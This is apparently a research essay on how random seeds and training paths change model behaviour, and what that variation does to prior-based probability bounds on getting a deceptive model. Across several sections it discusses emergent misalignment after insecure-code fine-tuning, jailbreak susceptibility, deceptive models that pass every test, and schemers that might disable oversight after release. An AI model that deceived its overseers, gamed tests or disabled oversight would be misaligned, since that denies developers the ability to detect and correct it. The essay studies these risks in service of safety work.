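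| Model | Weights | Δ with seed 100 | Δ with seed 200 | Effect present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | With both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | With one seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | With one seed |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | +0.11 (p = 0.732) | +0.35 (p = 0.299) | With neither seed |

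Of the 11 models with results for both seeds, two showed the effect with both, three with only one and six with neither. The twelfth model had results for only one seed.

In the three split results, two seeds on opposite sides of the threshold may have produced models that behave much the same. Llama-3.1-70B only just missed the threshold with seed 100. The third split model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had a Δ of +1.34 (p = 0.205) with one seed and +2.29 (p = 0.010) with the other. Those p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so noise alone could easily produce the gap of 0.95 between the seeds.

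Agreement between two seeds isn't conclusive. Two runs can easily both miss an effect that occurs only occasionally, and an effect that occurs in half of all runs would appear in both 25% of the time.

In all five models that showed the effect, it was larger with seed 200. This may be chance, since five independent comparisons would all go the same way one time in 16 if the seed made no difference. But if each seed put the code examples in the same order for every model, seed 200's order may have produced a larger effect.

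#### When the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last copy that did not score significantly worse than its secure counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. They conclude that the misbehaviour comes mostly from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, hence the "overtrained" in the title, and that developers can avoid it by stopping early.

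However, the right moment to stop depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the other model that showed the effect both times, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. At step 12, the model had learned only 75% of the skill.

The seeds differed more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The table gives the last step at which a copy did no worse than its secure counterpart, and how much of the coding skill it had learned by then.

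| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Step 20, 100% of the skill | Step 3, 6% of the skill |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 12, 0% of the skill | Step 32, 93% of the skill |

With one seed, the model learned the task first and became less truthful later, so stopping early would have worked. With the other, it became less truthful before it had learned much of the task, so there was no good point to stop. A developer who tested early stopping on a single run could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the next one. The exact training steps are uncertain because a copy of the model counts as safe whenever the test fails to detect a difference.

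Larger models still varied between seeds. The two open models that showed the effect both times were among the largest, but DeepSeek-V3.1's two seeds differed by 1.36 points, more than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the strength of the effect, but warn that a few very large models could account for it.

With different training data, the models differed less in whether they showed the effect at all. All 12 did worse on the unfinished sentences after the researchers fine-tuned them on reckless medical advice. Many of those sentences concern harm and safety, so the medical advice is a more direct guide to completing them than insecure code is. As with BERT, models seem to differ most where their training data does not determine the behaviour.

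### Two policies that fit the same examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out the work fairly, or always pick the cheapest crew. Both policies lead to the same choice in all 8,192 examples of the main fine-tuning data, so the examples don't distinguish between them.

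Before the fine-tuning, the models went through alignment midtraining, an extra stage of training on documents that describe how a model should behave. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text. The later fine-tuning examples did not settle which policy to follow. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two policies disagree. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents, 5% after the profit documents and 37% after unrelated text.

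The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the rules and still claimed to prefer them, so questioning it about the charter would not have revealed the change. When every example showed the choice the charter called for, all the models tested followed the charter 92% to 99% of the time, whatever text they had been trained on before.

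Baines and colleagues had only one run for most of these figures. To see how much the fine-tuning seed matters, they trained five sets of Gemma-3-12B models from the same midtrained starting points and plotted the results, but they did not state the size of the spread in the text. The spread among the control models is a rough substitute, since those models read nothing about the charter and should all follow it about equally often. The table shows how often Gemma-3-27B followed the charter after the ambiguous fine-tuning.

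| Midtraining documents | 5 million tokens | 19 million | 50 million | 190 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 48% | 46% | 62% | 75% |
| Unrelated text | 40% | 32% | 26% | 43% |

The control figures range from 26% to 43%, with no steady trend. Each comes from 3,000 decisions, so sampling error is about one percentage point. The different amounts of text may explain some of the range, but it suggests that two runs can differ by 10 points or more by chance. The charter documents' advantage of 8 and 14 points at the two smaller amounts is therefore weak evidence of an effect. Their advantage of 36 and 32 points at the two larger amounts is much harder to attribute to chance, as is the drop from 90% to 13%.

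### Does behaviour follow the pretraining or the fine-tuning?

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* compared pretraining and finetuning by measuring 32 cognitive biases, habits of judgement that depart from logic. One is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1 and compares the model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

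They took OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction collections, and fine-tuned each on both collections, using three seeds per combination. Similar biases among models fine-tuned on the same collection would point to the fine-tuning data as the source, while similar biases among models with the same pretraining would point to pretraining.

Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a test of general knowledge, and a few biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the versions that the original developers had fine-tuned. These correlations, which the paper calls strong, leave 65% to 76% of the variance unexplained. Some of that may be due to a less compute-intensive method of fine-tuning and a smaller version of one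 of the collections.

The researchers compared the two stages using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave 0.104, and grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Biases therefore follow the pretrained model more than the fine-tuning data, although at a score of 0.104 the groups based on pretrained model still overlap heavily.

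This does not show that the pretraining seed matters, because OLMo and T5 also differ in design, size and pretraining text. Lu and colleagues came closer, but their branches shared the first 99% of pretraining and differed only in the last 1%. Separating the effect of the seed from that of the text requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models, made from 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds each. They found that which requests a model fails to refuse depends far more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. A developer who pretrains a model once and repeats only the fine-tuning may therefore see only the smaller part of the variation.

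### What two, five or ten seeds can show

A few seeds are enough to detect a large effect that goes the same way every time, such as the rise in harmfulness that Fraser and colleagues found after fine-tuning, but they give only a rough idea of how much runs differ. If results follow a bell curve, one can work out how far the measured standard deviation may be from the true one:

| Seeds per condition | Where | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one (95% interval) |
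|---|---|---|
| 2 | Schreiber and Goldstein | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | *Planted in Pretraining* | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | Fehlauer and colleagues; Fraser and colleagues | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | van der Wal and colleagues | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 25 | MultiBERTs | 0.78 to 1.4 |

If three seeds gave a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1 point to nearly 13. Most of these studies average over many models, tests or prompts, which can narrow this range if the variation is similar across them.

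A bell curve is also a poor description of runs that occasionally fail. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million weights were abnormal. A random sample of three of those ten runs would miss both abnormal ones 47% of the time, and a sample of five would miss both 22% of the time.

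## What run-to-run variation does to a safety guarantee

Researchers who train with three or five seeds can easily miss a failure that affects one run in twenty, and very large models are too expensive to train even that many times. An argument from a prior seems to solve this problem because it gives the probability of a bad model without repeated training. We can calculate how much of that guarantee remains when real runs vary.

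### The guarantee as a bound

Let P be the posterior from the first section and B the set of bad functions, such as the deceptive ones. The guarantee is that their total probability is at most some small number ε:

$$P(B) = \sum_{f \in B} P(f) \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, a model drawn from P has at most a 1% chance of being bad.

Someone still has to show that ε is small, and good training data do not ensure it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v that fits the data slightly better. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian inference that covers neural networks. With U and V as the regions of weight space around the two solutions and n as the number of training examples, the theory gives approximately

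$$\log \frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx n\,\big[\ell(v) - \ell(u)\big] + \big[\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)\big] \log n$$

where ℓ is the loss and λ measures complexity. The first term favours the better fit and the second favours the simpler solution. Suppose that the aligned solution's loss is lower by 0.001 and its complexity is higher by 10 (invented numbers). After 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is −10 + 92 = 82, so the posterior favours the misaligned solution by a factor of about e⁸². The preference reverses only after about 117,000 examples. If the two solutions fit equally well, as an honest and a deceptive model might, the first term vanishes and more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

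### When training departs from the assumed distribution

Now suppose that ε is small for P, but that real training with random seeds follows a different distribution, Q. The total variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of functions A:

$$\delta = \max_A \big|P(A) - Q(A)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f \big|P(f) - Q(f)\big|$$

Since B is one such set, Q(B) can exceed P(B) by at most δ, so

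$$Q(B) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

With δ = 5%, a guarantee of 1% weakens to 6%. In the example with squares and circles, the posterior gave the colour, shape and "either" rules probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If real runs learned them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, δ would be 10%. If the "either" rule were the dangerous one, the risk would rise from 10% to 20%, which equals ε + δ. The real risk would instead be lower than the posterior's estimate, at 50% rather than 60%, if the colour rule were dangerous.

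The million-run experiment by Mingard and colleagues gives a rough minimum for δ. With correct labels, training produced functions outside the set common to both samples about 2.3 percentage points more often than the posterior did, which turns a 1% guarantee into 3.3% at best. With a fifth of the labels scrambled, the difference was 75 points. These are minimums because the researchers compared networks only by their answers to a small test set, and treating different functions as the same can hide a difference between P and Q but can't create one.

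Once δ is larger than ε, a better argument about the prior hardly improves the bound. With δ = 2.3%, an ε of one in a million still gives a bound of about 2.3%. A limit on the ratio between the training and posterior probabilities would be more useful. If training never makes any function more than c times as likely as the posterior does, then Q(B) ≤ cε. With c = 10, an ε of one in a million gives a bound of one in 100,000. Mingard and colleagues found that the two probabilities typically agree within a factor of ten, which would justify c = 10 if it held for every function. But a bad function may be too rare for anyone to measure its frequency by counting runs.

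### A bound that allows for training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a bound of this multiplying kind without assuming that training samples from the posterior. They propose an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true, which they call a Predictor, and a separate guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor rates the harm from releasing it as too likely. A dangerous Predictor is one that would make serious harm too likely even behind the guardrail. Their bound is

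$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both factors are defined by grouping all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the risk is at most one in a thousand. This limit holds however training runs are distributed across the bands, because it applies within each one.

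Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, with the Predictor repeatedly underestimating danger on just the queries that matter. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This condition excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions of a model by how they perform after release. The bound therefore doesn't apply to chatbots trained with that kind of reinforcement learning.

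Both expectations are open to doubt. One goal can produce many coordinated errors at once, so treating them as independent coincidences could greatly underestimate R_shell. Hubinger's counting argument relies on this, since a deceptive model needs only a goal and works out the rest as it runs. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a model would still have to make errors in a structured pattern, and that this pattern is rare at every level of loss, which is disputed.

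LeDoux's results with sorted data suggest that C_bad can also be large by accident. A network adding numbers modulo 9,973 can use 4,986 different waves, and by symmetry each should be the strongest in about one run in 5,000. With sorted data, the same wave was the strongest early in training for all six seeds. If that result holds, the order of the data made one outcome thousands of times more likely, although nothing in training referred to that outcome's consequences.

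### When the risk depends on the path

Even with δ = 0, an average over runs may describe none of them. Suppose that 70% of runs end in a basin where 0.1% of models are bad, and 30% end in one where 10% are. The overall risk is

$$0.7 \times 0.1\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 3.07\%$$

Before training, 3.07% is the correct estimate of the model's risk. After training, the model is in one basin or the other, and its risk is either 30 times lower or three times higher. A regulator who approved any recipe with a risk below 5% would approve this one, though three runs in ten would produce a model with double that risk. The 100 BERT copies split similarly, with 88 in one cluster and 12 in the other.

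A developer who knows which basin a run is in can use that information. One who knows only the posterior cannot.

### Many runs and many developers

If ten developers each train one model and each run has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad model is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

If each training run independently has a 6% chance of producing a model with a safety fault, the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 46%. Only new training runs raise this chance. Copying a finished model's weights to a million computers doesn't, though it does spread any fault the model has.

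Runs that share a starting point are not independent. If ten companies fine-tune the same pretrained model, and pretraining alone determines whether the results are bad, a 1% chance of a bad outcome is a 1% chance that all ten companies get one. This concern is realistic because Chang and colleagues found that the requests a small model fails to refuse depend heavily on its pretraining run.

A safety guarantee for a random run doesn't automatically hold for the best of several runs, because selecting a run can change the chance of releasing a bad model. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, and releases the one with the best test score. If bad models always scored highest, the risk would rise from 1% to 9.6%. If they always scored lowest, the developer would release a bad model only if all ten were bad, which has a chance of one in 10²⁰.

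### How many clean runs it takes

Developers could avoid the prior altogether by training many models and counting the bad ones. If a fraction p of runs is bad, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean runs leave plausible, with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate for large n but too high for small n. The table applies the exact formula to the numbers of runs in earlier experiments, as though every run had been clean.

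| Clean runs | An experiment of that size | Bad rates they rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fraser and colleagues, each model and dataset | Above 45% |
| 10 | van der Wal and colleagues, each model size | Above 26% |
| 25 | MultiBERTs | Above 11% |
| 100 | McCoy and colleagues | Above 3% |
| 300 | – | Above 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Mingard and colleagues | Above 0.0003% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 training runs of the same recipe without a failure, and changing the recipe could require a new count.

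The calculation also assumes that the test detects every bad model. If it detects only half, ruling out a 1% rate takes about 600 runs, and if it detects one in ten, about 3,000. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test might never fail one, in which case no number of clean runs would be evidence against deception. People therefore turn to priors for deception in particular.

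### A theorem about imitation

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a safety result that rests on a prior. Their agent learns to act as a demonstrator would, in a world that never resets, so one mistake can change everything that follows. The agent starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

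1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it. The designer sets α to a very small number.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and acts with those probabilities.
3. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives "send" 90% and "hold" 10%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The agent sends with probability 30%, holds with probability 10%, and asks with the remaining 60%. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept in step 1, the agent never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

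Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the true model, the agent always keeps the true model among its candidates. The agent asks questions less often over time. As an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the upper bound on its probability under the agent also falls towards zero, but very slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated travel business with 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Over 32,768 steps, the agent asked about 487 questions on average across 20 runs, and no client left. The theorem guarantees far less. If all the models start with equal weight, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the agent could have asked at every step without exceeding the limit. Cohen and colleagues consider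 this dependence on the starting weights a weakness and suggest reducing it by letting the agent watch the demonstrator first.

#### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires the list to include an exact model of the true demonstrator, with a positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ from the person. The agent also has to calculate exact Bayesian weights, the designer has to estimate w to choose α, and the demonstrator must be available to answer questions. The result about unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action the same way whether the agent or the demonstrator chose it.

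SGD doesn't meet these conditions. It returns one set of weights rather than a ranked list of alternatives, and its prior over functions is only implicit. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which announced the theorem. He compared finding a neural network to finding the single most probable hypothesis.

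Christiano also gave an example in which the agent must ask about every decision. There are N models, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the bad models propose the same catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. On every other decision, one bad model predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and all the other models propose it. The agent can't tell when the single dissenting model is right, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. He thought w might be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen replied that early observations would usually rule out a large share of the wrong models at once, so the weight on the true model would grow quickly. That growth would slow once the only wrong models left were ones that had predicted correctly so far but would later turn treacherous.

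The guarantee still depends on the ratio of treacherous models to the true one. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out a simple case with two possible actions and a demonstrator who always acts predictably. If treacherous models have total prior weight m and the true model has weight at least h, the agent needs to ask roughly log(1/m) + m/h questions, or about 15 when m = 1% and h = 0.1%. Christiano agreed but gave a significant probability to m/h being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. m/h is close to the ratio that Hubinger measures in bits, so the theorem replaces an unknown probability of deception with an unknown number of questions.

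#### Using several runs in place of a posterior

Kosoy suggested approximating the list of models by training a population of networks from different random starts. Run-to-run variation would then be useful, because networks that learn different solutions disagree, and the agent can use that disagreement to decide when to ask. Under Cohen and colleagues' rule, one good network is enough to block any action it would never take, as long as its weight is high enough for the agent to keep it.

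The population still has to be large enough to include a good network. If 12% of runs end in a different cluster, as with the BERT copies, 24 runs give a 95% chance of including at least one from that cluster. If the odds against an honest model are ten bits, or 1,024 to 1, about 710 runs give an even chance of including one. At 10,000 bits, no feasible number of runs would be enough. The agent would also have to run every network in the population whenever it acts.

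### Whether the variation reaches a model's goals

A defender of prior-based arguments could reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. Seeds change how BERT treats sentences with subject and object swapped or how an image classifier handles pixelated photographs, but many different training paths may still lead a model to the same goals.

That may be true of goals that the training data test directly. When every example followed the charter, the dispatchers trained by Baines and colleagues nearly always did too, whatever they had read before. The data can't separate goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an earlier post on predicting AI motivations, describes three kinds of motive that would do equally well:

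- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to be the model that developers keep.
- A schemer wants developers to keep it so that it can gain power for some other purpose later.
- A kludge is a collection of habits that earned reward, such as flattering users.

The post assumes that one way of behaving earns the most reward and argues that all three models would adopt it in training. After release their behavior would differ, and only the schemer would have a reason to disable oversight in pursuit of long-term power. The method looks for patterns of thought that would cause their own selection. It compares finished motives much as a prior does, and the post says that this leaves out many of the particular paths by which motives arise.

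The BERT copies differed most in behaviour that training leaves open, so it would be surprising if a lack of data kept goals from varying. Inductive bias could still make goals uniform, as it does in Hubinger's example of coloured shapes, but uniform goals are not necessarily good. In his low path-dependence case, Hubinger forecasts that every run will end in deception, so there would be no variation between seeds and ε would be close to 1.

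Another reply is that a distribution over seeds is still a distribution. This is correct, and the bound holds exactly if Q replaces P. But nobody can work out Q(B) from a prior and a training set alone. Developers would have to estimate it by counting runs, or prove something about it, as Bengio and colleagues try to do.

### Where path dependence helps

Hebbar and Hubinger argue that high path dependence would make tests during training more reliable. If a model keeps the properties it acquires early, developers can test for bad ones while the model is still simple and expect the results to hold at the end of training. Early interventions would also last, and a model that learned to answer honestly on questions people could check would be more likely to stay honest on other questions.

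The example with two basins shows what an early test could be worth. Suppose that a run's basin is fixed after 20% of training, as the point where copies stay connected was for ResNet-50, and that a test at that stage identifies the basin correctly 90% of the time. The developer stops every run that appears to be in the dangerous basin. Of the runs that continue, 95.5% are in the safe one, and the risk is

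$$0.955 \times 0.1\% + 0.045 \times 10\% \approx 0.55\%$$

The test cuts the 3.07% risk by more than 80%. It stops about a third of runs, which adds about 10% to the computation needed for each finished model. If later training moved runs freely between basins, the test would not reduce the risk.

Timing matters more for deception than for most faults. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger recommends inspecting a model's internal workings before it becomes deceptive, because it has no reason to hide anything then. He doubts that developers could repair it later. He predicts that retraining a model caught deceiving would probably make it more careful about when to defect, since that is a smaller change than replacing its goals.

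Persistence preserves bad properties as well as good ones. In the calculation with a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one, a process that followed the posterior would switch to the aligned solution once it had enough data. A path-dependent run that settled on the simple solution early might never leave it.

Hebbar and Hubinger describe two further problems that high path dependence would cause. Some proposals for safe AI rely on building a particular prior into training, such as one that favours small circuits or fast computation. This would be nearly impossible, because training would find the solutions that are easy to reach, whatever the prior favoured. Results would also be less consistent between laboratories. A company that followed another's recipe with small differences in software or data could get a model with different safety properties, so a guarantee might hold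 only for exact copies of the procedure. Hebbar and Hubinger note, as a possible safeguard, that a change large enough to spoil alignment might also spoil the model's abilities, which the company would notice.

### Carlsmith's arguments about the path to scheming

Carlsmith thinks scheming is more likely if training is path dependent, and examines two ways it could arise. Both require situational awareness, which means the model understands that it is in training and how training works. They also require the model to have a goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of activity for which training rewards it.

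In one story, early training gives the model a long-term goal that happens to go along with high reward. When the model later becomes situationally aware, it sees that playing along with training would serve that goal. Carlsmith thinks the weak point is explaining why training would produce an ambitious long-term goal at all. Curiosity or a taste for power may help within many episodes, but nothing rewards a model for pursuing them after the episode ends, and developers can penalise such behaviour before the model knows enough to hide it. However, developers may not think of every goal they need to test for, or know when awareness begins. Pretraining on text could also leave a model close to awareness from the start.

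In the other story, training turns the model into a schemer. The model is already situationally aware, but its goal is slightly wrong, so it misses some reward. SGD makes the easiest change that would fix this. Almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a model a reason to seek reward during training, so there are many such goals, and one is probably close to the model's current goal. Carlsmith compares this to a house with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles. The nearest is probably Chinese, even if each restaurant is about equally likely to be close. But he notes that the number of Chinese restaurants would matter less if they were all in the same district. Schemers' goals may be similarly clustered, because they all require the model to care about something beyond the episode.

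He has three objections to this story:

- **SGD works in small steps.** It follows the gradient, so each small step towards scheming would have to increase the reward. Hubinger's example is a single change, from wanting gold coins in this episode to wanting them for ever, and Carlsmith doubts that going part of the way would help.
- **Early training already points towards harmless goals.** A model that wants round gold objects needs only a small correction to want gold coins, which may be an easier change than making its goal permanent.
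- **Real models may be messy.** If a model is a tangle of habits directed at the current episode, turning all of them towards long-term power would take much more work than adjusting a single separate goal.

None of these settles the matter for him. A network has so many weights that SGD might still reach scheming gradually, and he finds the two stories together "fairly worrying". He also describes how the path might not matter. If SGD favors one kind of model strongly enough, continued training could gradually remove scheming because it takes extra reasoning, or turn an honest model into a schemer because a schemer's goal can be simpler.

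If the path does matter, the goal a model holds when it becomes situationally aware plays the same role as the basin in the earlier example. The risk would be low in runs with a nearly correct goal at that point and much higher in runs with an ambitious long-term goal. Averaging over seeds would hide this difference, but inspecting the model at that point might reveal it.

### When a model influences its own training data

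In most of the experiments so far, different runs trained on the same examples. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions determine what it learns from next, so small differences between runs can also grow through the data they train on.

Suppose a model has two strategies that earn equal reward. It starts with a weight of 1 on each, picks a strategy with probability proportional to its weight, and adds 1 to that weight after each use. Over a long run, the first strategy's share of uses settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. One run in five ends up using one of the strategies more than 90% of the time. If the model picks the first strategy at the first step, that strategy's final share is two thirds on average. If the model instead learned from a fixed set of examples split evenly between the two strategies, every run would end near 50%.

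The posterior formula doesn't apply directly here because it takes the training set S as given, and S now differs from run to run. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding this kind of feedback within a training run. But they allow the observed effects of one Predictor's answers into a later Predictor's dataset, so a difference between two early models could still affect later ones.

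Feedback may also continue after release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that AI motives will keep changing during deployment, particularly if models gain better memory, communicate more with other copies and control more of their own learning. A bound on the model at the end of training would not cover those changes.
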